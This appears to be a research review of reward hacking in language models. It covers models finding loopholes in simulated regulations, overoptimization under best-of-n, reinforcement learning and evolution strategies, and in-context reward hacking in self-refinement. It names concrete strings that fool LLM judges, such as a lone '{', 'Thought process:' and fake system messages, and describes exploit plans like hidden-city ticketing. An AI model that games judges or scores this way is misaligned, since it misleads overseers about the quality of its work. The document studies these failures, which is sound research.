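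They also adapted a second algorithm, differential evolution. The language model finds where two prompts differ and mutates only those parts, on the reasoning that wording shared by two good prompts probably helps. It then combines the mutated parts with the best prompt so far and crosses the result with an existing prompt. The new prompt replaces the existing one if it scores higher. On seven classification tasks, the genetic version averaged 76.3% and the differential version 77.1%, compared with 71.1% for handwritten instructions.

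Liu and colleagues used the genetic version with plans in place of prompts. Best-of-n supplied the first population.

In the *reinforcement learning* arm, the model wrote six plans per round for ten rounds, and its weights were updated after each round. A plan that broke a patch got a reward of zero. Any other plan got 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 for its rank in the group. The margin by which a plan won did not affect its reward. There was no KL penalty, but at each position the model sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens, and among those only from the ones that made up the top 80% of the probability, so its own probabilities still ruled out many unusual words.

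The cleanest comparison is between reinforcement learning and iterated prompting, because both got patches but only reinforcement learning changed the weights. Best-of-n differs from reinforcement learning in both respects, since it got no patches and left the weights unchanged.

### Known loopholes in real regulations

Recall is the share of the real amendments that at least one of a method's strategies would have run into, averaged over the environments. Precision is the share of a method's strategies that match any amendment. These are the Historical results:

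| Method | Recall, first strategy found | Recall, first ten | Recall, all | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 33.75% | 51.56% | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Iterated prompting | 31.87% | 42.81% | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.44% | 53.12% | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 60.94% | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The recall figures are consistent with ten amendments per environment, or 320 in all. If that is the total, reinforcement learning found 196 of them, best-of-n 172, EvoPrompt 171 and iterated prompting 137.

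Changing the weights raised recall by 18 points over iterated prompting. This could be because fixed weights restrain a model or because iterated prompting is a poor search method. Clark calls the tasks "basically capability evals with some dash of grey morality layered on top", and better search does raise recall. Telling the two explanations apart would require a measure of true reward or a comparison at equal scores.

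Reinforcement learning's lead over best-of-n is harder to attribute to training. Both methods start from the same model, yet reinforcement learning was already 10.6 points ahead on the first strategy found, and its final lead was smaller, at 7.5 points. Unless the first success usually came after several weight updates, much of the gap must have another cause, such as chance or how the researchers decided which plan came first.

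Iterated prompting did worse than drawing 60 plans with no feedback. One reason may be that a plan that touches a patched loophole fails even if it also contains a new one, a rule that didn't affect best-of-n. The list of prohibitions may also have led the model to write more compliant plans. Either way, feedback in the prompt made exploits rarer here, whereas OPRO's scored examples made high-scoring instructions more common.

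The table also indicates that the exploits were common under the prior. In best-of-n, a single plan from the untrained model matched about a third of the known loopholes on average. A loophole with a probability of only about 1.2% per plan has an even chance of appearing in 60 draws, and best-of-n found more than half of the known loopholes. The prior could therefore offer little protection.

Pretraining probably supplied many of these exploits. Liu and colleagues took the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, which are also typical training text. One airline plan, which matched nine of the ten amendments, gave advice that travelers have long shared. It recommended "hidden city" tickets, where the traveler gets off at a stopover because the longer trip is cheaper, and carry-on luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final destination.

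In the drug patent environment, the patches followed the order of the real reforms, starting with a 2003 law on delays to generic drugs and a 2013 court ruling on payments for delay, then moving to proposals that nobody has enacted. Liu and colleagues describe this match as a tendency, not a guarantee. The order may partly reflect how much people have written about each loophole.

### Planted loopholes in familiar and invented worlds

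Reinforcement learning loses its lead when the researchers invent the loopholes themselves. The table gives recall over all strategies.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

EvoPrompt is narrowly ahead on Synthetic, and plain sampling beats reinforcement learning by 8.5 points on Fictional. Liu and colleagues explain that the exploits in each of these environments cluster around one planted loophole, so a method that keeps adapting has little left to find. Real regulations have several weaknesses that interact. This explains why reinforcement learning would lose some of its lead, but not why it would fall well behind sampling.

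The number of attempts matters too. When the researchers trained only on the Historical environments and tested on the other two sets, the best saved model beat direct training by more than 15 points on both, which would put it ahead of every method in the table. However, they chose that model by its results, and it was trained on many more plans than the 60 per environment that each method in the table got.

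Moving the same rules to a fantasy world raised best-of-n's recall from 44% to 61%. Only the wording had changed, so the difference must come from how the starting model responds to it, or from chance, since 20 environments is a small sample. The model may associate fantasy games with clever ways around the rules. Its later training may also make it more careful about schools and hospitals than about guilds and sanctums.

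The model's refusals partly fit the second explanation. When asked directly to hack each system and find a loophole, the model refused much more often in the Synthetic environments than in the Fictional ones. When the task was to earn points, it almost never refused in any environment, although its plans exploited the same kinds of loopholes. When later asked to criticize the plans from reinforcement learning, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes, mostly where the plan used explicit legal or ethical language. As with the commercial loops in the previous section, alignment training seems to offer little restraint when an exploit looks like ordinary work.

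### Severe plans that few people could carry out

Finding many loopholes is different from finding harmful ones. Liu and colleagues had Gemini rate the strategies from 1 to 4 on severity and feasibility. On the Historical set, the averages were:

| Method | Severity | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompt | 2.947 | 1.914 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.932 | 2.796 |

EvoPrompt had the highest severity of the four methods, but its plans were much less feasible and less specific about which rule they exploited. Severity measures the harm a plan would cause if someone carried it out, so an impossible plan can still get a 4. Feasibility measures whether a real actor with plausible resources could carry out the plan.

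A language model can merge two plans into a third that reads smoothly but depends on cooperation or money that the actor doesn't have. From pretraining, a model learns how such plans sound, but much less about whether they would succeed. The simulator is a weak check because it works from the plan's own description. If a company in the plan "coordinates with all regional partners", the simulator may award the points without checking whether the partners have a reason to agree.

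The prior and the simulator can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning used both and its plans were more feasible. EvoPrompt passes the text of its best plans to the next generation, so an exaggeration that raises the score can survive and combine with others. Reinforcement learning generates each plan from scratch, using a model that ten small updates have changed only somewhat. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the earlier argument about why the bounds on best-of-n don't apply to loops.

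The search with fixed weights moved further from realistic plans than the one that changed the weights, even though a language model wrote every word in both. This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, since the prior kept the plans readable but not realistic.

A further test suggests that many of EvoPrompt's strategies were also less distinct than they looked. The researchers pooled the strategies from all methods and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds. Many of EvoPrompt's strategies failed in the early rounds, while those from reinforcement learning lasted markedly longer. Closing a single loophole in isolation, however, took about as many patches for EvoPrompt as for reinforcement learning.

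### A 25-fold gap in one environment

The most striking comparison is from a social media environment, where successive strategies from reinforcement learning scored 115, 5,467, 10,260, 11,000 and 17,980 points. Iterated prompting never scored above 720, so reinforcement learning's best score was 25 times as high.

The scoring explains much of the size of this gap. A post earns one point per 1,000 views, with no upper limit, and 20 points for reaching its audience. It loses 10 points if the content is removed and 100 if the account is suspended. If nearly all the points came from views, 17,980 points means about 18 million views and 720 points means about 720,000. These view counts are a simulator's predictions, and one change in a plan, such as using many accounts, could multiply them.

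Clark lists gaming social-media algorithms among the Synthetic environments. Across that set, reinforcement learning's recall was only 5.5 points higher than iterated prompting's, so the large gap in score accompanied a modest average difference in loopholes found.

Training doesn't always raise the best score, either. In a longer run on airline tickets, the highest score came in the first round, before any weight update. With credit cards, it came in the second round. Patches make high scores harder to reach as a run continues, which may hide some improvement. Even so, these runs are hard to reconcile with a typical 25-fold advantage.

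### Temperature, penalties and longer runs

Liu and colleagues varied several settings, but only for reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how temperature or extra rounds would affect iterated prompting or EvoPrompt.

They tested temperature on three Historical environments: insider share sales, international tax and bankruptcy. Average recall was 0.57 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.67 at 0.5, 0.70 at both 0.7 and the default of 1, and 0.80 at 1.5. This rise would be expected if a prior restrains less at higher temperatures, but the effect is small and so is the test. With ten amendments per environment, the model found four fewer loopholes out of 30 at 0.3 than at 1, and results for insider sales rose and fell without a clear trend.

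Unlike OPRO, this search did not get worse above a temperature of 1. Its prompts contained no scored examples that the model could ignore, and the limit on improbable tokens kept the text coherent.

A KL penalty made almost no difference. As its coefficient β rose from 0.001 to 0.5, average recall stayed between 0.67 and 0.73, within one loophole of the result with no penalty. This is unsurprising because common exploits are already close to the prior. Ten updates may also have changed the model too little for the penalty to matter.

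In a separate test on all the Historical environments, the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed recall. Raising the penalty has no effect on a plan if the simulator predicts no penalty for it, and many loopholes are valuable because they comply with the rules.

The researchers also extended five runs from 10 rounds to 100:

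| Environment | Distinct loopholes | Best score | Step of best score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 72,000 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 355 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 4,425 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 13,150 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 328 | 1 | 80% |

Additional rounds kept adding loopholes, but scores did not improve after the peak. In four of the environments, no plan passed in the final round. Many patches banned the wording of a plan but not its underlying mechanism, so later plans often reworded an old exploit to fit the patches. The count of distinct loopholes therefore probably overstates how many different exploits the model found.

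The 100-round airline run found seven of the ten known loopholes, while the single plan described above matched nine. Differences between runs, or between the judge's decisions, can evidently be as large as many of the effects in this study.

### The judge, the model and the answer key

Gemini decided whether a strategy matched an amendment, and two checks of these decisions gave different results. In one, ten annotators with legal backgrounds agreed with it only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the other, it agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs, for a kappa of 0.86. Its mistakes there included counting a plan as a match when the plan did exactly what the amendment required, and missing a plan that depended on a condition the amendment removed without naming it.

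Two annotators also checked how the simulator translated plans into actions. Of the 46 cases where it recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted the translation in 34. The scores are therefore fairly noisy, and any of the optimizers could have exploited that noise.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Qwen could predict the simulator's preferences. Given two plans for the same prompt, it picked the higher-scoring one 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and mostly favored whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the discoveries do more than exploit the simulator. But random mutation can exploit a judge without predicting its preferences, so an optimizer doesn't need that ability.

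The main comparison used only one planning model. Liu told *Science* that the team chose a relatively weak model because of cost, and that stronger ones might find more loopholes, according to ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026). With the same training, four other open models reached a recall of 46% to 52% on the Historical set. All four found fewer loopholes than Qwen3-30B-A3B did by plain sampling, so the choice of starting model can matter as much as the search method. The study has no plain-sampling results for the other four, so it is unclear whether training helped them.

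The answer key is also incomplete, because it contains only the loopholes that regulators noticed. A strategy that matches none of them lowers precision, even if it would work. Unnoticed loopholes do seem to exist. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find many apparently unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. They also say that courts neutralize most exploits by interpreting the law. SocioHack has no courts, so a plan that satisfies the wording of every rule can succeed there even if a judge would reject it.

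## Changing the weights: gradient training, random perturbation and the starting model

The planning model in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* wrote many exploits before any training, so its reinforcement learning results are weak evidence about the harder case of exploits that a model rarely produces. Wahi notes that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so an exploit can be too rare to appear in a practical number of samples but never strictly impossible. Best-of-n can make such an exploit at most n times as probable, but training has no such limit and can make it common on every prompt.

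### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning in 2022

The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3 models. They needed too many measurements to pay for human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model using each small model's score as the proxy reward, and treated the large reward model's "gold" score as the true reward. This design lets researchers measure the true reward exactly, but that reward includes the large reward model's mistakes.

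From the same starting model, they ran best-of-n, which leaves the weights alone, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Gold scores rose and then fell under both. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold scores:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak | d = α/2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
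| Back at the starting level | 4 times the KL divergence of the peak | about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak |

The constant α measures the gain from optimization, and β measures the loss from the proxy's errors. The last two rows follow from the formulas. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 draws, and the curve correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

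Reinforcement learning looks gentler when plotted this way, but only because it uses far more KL divergence for the same effect. At equal proxy reward, it looks much more like best-of-n. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher peak gold score. So reinforcement learning, which could change the weights, got at least as much true reward out of the proxy as best-of-n, which could only select from the starting model's samples. This is early evidence against the idea that fixed weights protect true reward, though best-of-n is a much simpler optimizer than a language model that reads its own scored history.

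Gao and colleagues also compared starting models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. If a better model of human writing restrained optimization more strongly, the larger one should have exploited the proxy less. The larger model began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller model's. Both gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few for a firm conclusion, and both models had been fine-tuned on human demonstrations after pretraining.

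A KL penalty did not help either. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, but didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Later work showed that the KL formula for best-of-n gives only an upper bound, though probably a close one for long answers, and that true reward does not always rise and then fall. In Wahi's counterexample, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. It gives every output the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n never lowers the true reward. The fitted curves therefore describe one family of reward models rather than all flawed scores.

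### Random noise instead of gradients

Random mutation can work on weights as well as on texts. *Evolution strategies* improve a model without calculating any gradient. Each round has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each copy.
2. Have every copy answer the training prompts, and record its reward.
3. Rescale the N rewards so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
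4. Multiply each copy's noise by its rescaled reward, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to the original weights.

In symbols, with weights θ, noise εᵢ, rescaled rewards Rᵢ and step size α, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ εᵢ.

Evolution strategies move the weights toward the noise added to copies that did better than average and away from the noise added to worse copies. Earlier work typically used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) needed only 30 for language models with billions of weights.

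They compared the method with several kinds of reinforcement learning, including GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a gradient step makes the tokens in the better-than-average answers more likely.

One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With the same number of evaluations, evolution strategies beat every reinforcement learning variant on all seven starting models. Qwen2.5-7B solved 66.8% of the puzzles after training with evolution strategies, compared with 57.5% after training with the best reinforcement learning variant. So if evolution strategies exploit a flawed score less than reinforcement learning does, weak optimization is not the obvious reason.

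### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues used a flawed score that rewarded conciseness. For each prompt, they chose the shortest correct answer and penalized the model for every character its answer was over or under that length. The reward did not depend on whether the model's answer was right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on only two prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly if all birds can. They evaluated it on eight other questions, such as what the capital of France is.

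Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 rounds, so the number of evaluations was equal. The researchers repeated each setting four times. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the perfect length and 0 is 2,000 characters off.

| Method | KL penalty β | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | in some runs |
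| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | none |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | none |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | none |
| Evolution strategies, more noise | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | none |

Hacking here meant answering with a few nonsensical symbols instead of words. Models trained with GRPO sometimes did this when the penalty was small or absent, while models trained with evolution strategies never did. But GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167 produced no hacking either, and its proxy reward of 0.911 was close to the best result for evolution strategies. A light penalty therefore removed the difference in hacking, but the difference in KL divergence remained.

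The averages exclude the runs that hacked the reward, which weakens the comparison. A model that replies with one or two symbols scores almost 1 on these prompts, so those runs may have had the highest rewards. Excluding them probably also explains why GRPO without a penalty seems to have stayed closer to the starting model than GRPO with one.

Qiu and colleagues also don't report how many answers were correct. They treat a low KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its abilities, because the two correlate strongly, but KL divergence doesn't measure true reward. They ran evolution strategies only twelve times in this experiment, four times at each of three noise levels. Zero hacked runs out of twelve is compatible with a true hacking rate of up to 22%.

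The reward also put little pressure on the model to abandon correct answers. On the addition prompt, "8" and "#" both get a perfect score, so an optimizer loses no reward by keeping the correct answer, which starts out far more probable. A reward that scored nonsense above correct answers would be a much harder test.

### Why noise in the weights might exploit less

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, reinforcement learning samples at every token, so it has many chances to find a single symbol that raises the reward, whereas evolution strategies add random noise only once to each copy of the model. Second, evolution strategies improve the average reward of many slightly different models. This makes a hacked solution hard to reach if its neighbors in weight space score badly, which they think is usually the case.

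*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It cites evidence that methods of this kind, which use evaluations instead of gradients, favor flatter optima, where small changes to the weights do little harm. But models with slightly different weights only have to score well on the *proxy* reward. A habit of padding summaries probably survives small weight changes as well as a habit of writing good summaries does, so the argument applies only to exploits that such changes would disrupt.

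Temperature might be a simpler explanation. Each perturbed copy always wrote its most likely next token (a temperature of zero), while GRPO has to sample to get different answers to compare. If the starting model would answer with a stray symbol once in 10,000 tries, GRPO would produce about three such answers, on average, among its 30,000 per prompt. Evolution strategies would produce one only if the noise made the symbol a copy's most likely output. If this explanation is right, the prior did restrain the model, but only because the copies always chose the most likely token. Running evolution strategies with sampled answers would test this.

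The claim has grown since the paper first appeared in 2025. The February 2026 version calls evolution strategies "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than gradient-based methods, and adds that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. Qiu and colleagues' poster for the 2026 ICML conference still lists "Less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages. Apart from a 2018 study of much smaller networks, the only evidence is still the experiment with two training prompts.

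### How far the weights move

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared how evolution strategies and GRPO change a model's weights. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, with no KL penalty for GRPO. When they trained the model on one task at a time, both methods reached similar accuracy. But after Countdown, evolution strategies had moved the weights a distance of 87 from the starting model, and GRPO had moved them a distance of 1. GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, while evolution strategies changed nearly all of them. The two methods also moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

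A random walk explains the large distance. If the reward had no influence at all, the expected squared distance after T rounds would be

α² · T · d / N,

where d is the number of weights. With α = 0.00075, 100 rounds, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, this gives a distance of 86.6, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. Nearly all the movement is therefore noise that has little effect on the task, and the useful part is tiny by comparison. Models partway between the two solutions performed about as well as either.

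Distance in the weights is therefore a poor indicator of how much a method has changed the model's behavior. On Countdown, evolution strategies produced a lower KL divergence than GRPO (0.21 against 0.38) despite moving the weights 87 times as far. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' result for short answers.

The advantage did not extend to tasks outside the current training. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on the four tasks in sequence, the mathematics stage changed its chemistry answers by an average KL divergence of 0.62 under evolution strategies and 0.01 under GRPO. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU had fallen by 3.7 points under evolution strategies and risen by 0.8 under GRPO, although evolution strategies did better on a test of instruction-following. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also links the method's large, dense updates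 to the loss of earlier abilities.

These tasks reward correct answers, so they don't test whether either method exploits a flawed score. But the results do cast doubt on the claim about ethical guardrails. If random noise slowly damages abilities that the reward doesn't measure, it could damage guardrails too, even without reward hacking.

### Predicting the first loophole

All these comparisons hold the starting model's habits fixed and vary the optimizer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) instead varied the starting habits and kept the optimizer fixed. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on math problems. Its only reward came from a judge model that compared each answer with the reference solution. A rule-based checker measured whether the answers were correct, but its results did not affect the reward.

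Such judges have odd blind spots. Some accept a lone "{" as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind. Before training, they measured two rates for each one: the *propensity*, which is how often the starting model produces the pattern, and the judge's *false-positive rate*, which is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The training used 256 responses per step, so the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

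exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

They predicted that the model would exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

The unmodified model produced almost no exploits to test this on. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 patterns, about one in 9,200. Even a judge that accepted them all would reward only 0.03 exploits per step. The researchers therefore raised the model's propensity for each pattern by briefly fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploit strings. They trained three versions of the model, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A pattern's share did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

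The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only 6 runs, and the one with the highest propensity in only 2. The three runs without planted exploits had no exploitation.

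The 12 successes are less independent than they sound, because those runs started from only three fine-tuned models. The exploit strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is far from normal. So Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two planted patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total. They chose pairs in which exposure pointed to one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate pointed to the other, and recorded their predictions in advance. Exposure was right in all six. These are three of them:

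| Run | Planted pattern | Propensity | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.2% | 61% | 3.4 | 50 |
| 1 | claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.4% | 90% | 0.9 | 70 |
| 2 | "{" | 2.6% | 69% | 4.6 | 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.6% | 86% | 1.2 | 170 |
| 3 | claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
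| 3 | fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

A judge's overall accuracy did not show how well it would resist exploitation. One judge had been fine-tuned from another to check answers. It was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. Some newer judges are much harder to exploit. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

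### How much protection a low starting rate gives

Exploitation began at a step roughly proportional to one over the exposure. In the main runs, a pattern typically collected a few hundred rewards before it took hold, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. The natural rate is about 70 times lower than that, so the starting model's habits kept it from exploitation for all 300 steps.

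If the relationship held that far beyond the measured range, a pattern that started at the natural rate would take over after about 11,000 steps, even with a judge that always accepted it. It might never take over. Lyu and colleagues saw planted strings fade during training unless the judge accepted them, and an exploit adds less reward as a model gets better at mathematics.

Best-of-n would need far fewer samples. On a problem the model can't solve, it would have an even chance of drawing one of the 14 patterns within about 6,400 attempts, and a single accepted exploit would be selected. Training for 300 steps uses 76,800 responses, but the model's behavior changes only after hundreds of rewards for the same pattern. At the same number of evaluations, gradient training can therefore be safer than selection with fixed weights when an exploit is very rare, the reverse of what the hypothesis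 would suggest.

Fine-tuning a model on data that includes a few examples of a pattern may also undo the restraint that pretraining provided. In the runs with "{" planted at 2%, only 40 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples contained it, yet they raised its rate to about 2.5%, more than 200 times the natural rate of all 14 patterns combined.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on a set of hard problems, which the starting model solved in one or two of eight tries, and a set of easy ones, which it solved in five to seven. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems; on the easy ones, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not lead to it.

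The reason is that GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer counts in the update with a weight of

√( 7(1 − q) / 8q ).

On hard problems, the exploitable judges initially accepted about 20% of answers, which gives a weight of roughly 1.9, while on easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives a weight of only about 0.7. An exploit also gains only if it does better than the average answer. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time is accepted far more often than honest attempts by a model that solves one problem in six, but less often than those of a model that usually gets the answer right. The two problem sets also came from somewhat different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

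So pretraining can protect a model regardless of how rare the exploit is, because a model that already does the task well gains little by cheating. This protection is weakest on tasks at the edge of the model's abilities, where people are most likely to want an optimizer.

### Later takeovers

Exposure predicted which exploit came first, but not which one a run ended with. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern appeared 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. These later patterns had exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than those of any pattern that took hold in the main runs.

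The comparison within each group also explains this. Early in training, a pattern is compared with honest attempts that the judge mostly rejects, so the exploit that collects rewards fastest becomes dominant. Once most answers use "{", the average acceptance rate approaches 69%, the rate at which the judge accepts "{". The judge accepts "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so that pattern now does better than average and spreads. The fake system message in the third run could not spread this way, because the judge accepted it much less often than the pattern that was already dominant.

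A low starting probability thus delayed exploitation or prevented it within the budget, but did not determine the final outcome. In all six runs with a later exploit, that exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. These included both main runs and runs in which the researchers had blocked one pattern. With enough training, the judge's weaknesses seem to matter more than the model's initial tendencies.

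A pattern can take over late only if the model is still producing it by then. In another run with the same two patterns as the table's first run, the judge again accepted the claim about theorems more often than its rival. But the model had stopped producing that claim by the time it would have had an advantage, and kept using the first exploit. The patterns that did take over late also started at 0.4% to 0.7% of answers, dozens of times the natural rate of all 14 patterns combined, so these runs don't show that a rare exploit would eventually take over. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model, on patterns they already knew about.

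## Repeated self-refinement: what more iterations do when the weights stay fixed

When Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against a flawed judge, the model was typically rewarded for an exploit hundreds of times before it became a habit. A model with fixed weights can't form habits this way, but changes can still accumulate in its text. In *self-refinement*, a model writes a draft, then repeatedly criticizes and rewrites it, with each rewrite starting from the previous one. Suppose every rewrite makes an essay 10% longer. Each step looks normal, but after ten rounds the essay is 2.6 times its original length, which the model would rarely have produced in one rewrite.

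Two papers from 2024 studied how such loops fail and called the failure *in-context reward hacking*, in which the score rises over a conversation while quality stagnates or side effects build up. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later studies have tested parts of the idea on newer models.

### Essays that a model wrote and graded

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had language models edit 23 college application essays. The same model acted as judge and author, at a temperature of 0.7. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, added an overall score and gave written advice. The author then rewrote the essay. Twenty-three human raters graded the drafts against the same rubric. Three people rated each draft, and nobody rated two drafts from the same run.

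With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. During editing, the judge's scores rose far above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's did not. The two agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. On the other criteria, the human scores either stopped improving after the first round or declined toward the end.

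GPT-4 also overrated its own rewrites, but to a lesser degree, and human raters' scores were rising again by the last rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models are too few to show that, and a checklist experiment described below found the opposite.

The study can't show whether pretraining restrained the author, because it didn't test any other kind of optimizer on the same essays. It also optimized the score only weakly, because each run had five rewrites and every rewrite became the new draft, even if the judge scored it lower.

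### What the judge had read

A fresh copy of the model also graded each draft without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Anything in the essays that fools GPT-3.5 should have inflated the fresh copy's scores too, so the inflation seems to come from the conversation rather than the essays. A judge that sees its own advice followed by a rewrite may score the rewrite higher because it predicts an improvement.

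One published sample run from GPT-3.5 shows how little the text had to change:

| Draft | Change from the previous draft | Average of the judge's five criterion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 5.8 |
| 1 | light rewording throughout | 7.6 |
| 2 | reworded opening, two new closing sentences | 8.6 |
| 3 | none | 8.0 |

The judge gave draft 2 a 9 for detail but gave the identical draft 3 a 7. It repeated its previous praise word for word before adding some new suggestions. Proxy reward rose by more than two points in this run, but the result is an ordinary essay, not an extreme solution.

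Pan and colleagues suggest instead that the judge and author drift toward the same misreadings of the rubric when they share a context. They varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. When both roles saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The conversation alone doesn't explain this, since a judge with three rounds of history should be easy to sway whatever the author sees. But with 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a real gap.

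Training against a model's own verdicts can produce errors that also fool a fresh judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models this way on grade-school math, without reference answers and with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and a strict panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of them. This would fit the idea that exploits are milder when the weights stay fixed, but the tasks and models differ too much from those in fixed-weight studies to compare the results directly, and most of the gap between acceptance and accuracy existed before training.

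### Damage that builds up without a score

The other 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, covers loops that refine an output and loops in which an agent revises its general approach after feedback. In the experiment on refining outputs, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets became more engaging and more toxic. Jane Pan and her co-authors distinguish this from their own result because toxicity was a side effect that the score wasn't meant to measure. But for someone who wants a popular account that isn't toxic, engagement, the proxy reward, rose while the true reward may well have fallen.

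Quality can also fall when the model has no score to optimize. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 turned an analysis of rice yields into advice for farmers and revised it ten times. In each round, the model wrote code for further analyses and added the results to the advice, with the whole conversation in its context. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models later rated all 11 versions, presented in random order, on a scale from 1 to 7.

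| Raters | First version | Peak | After ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

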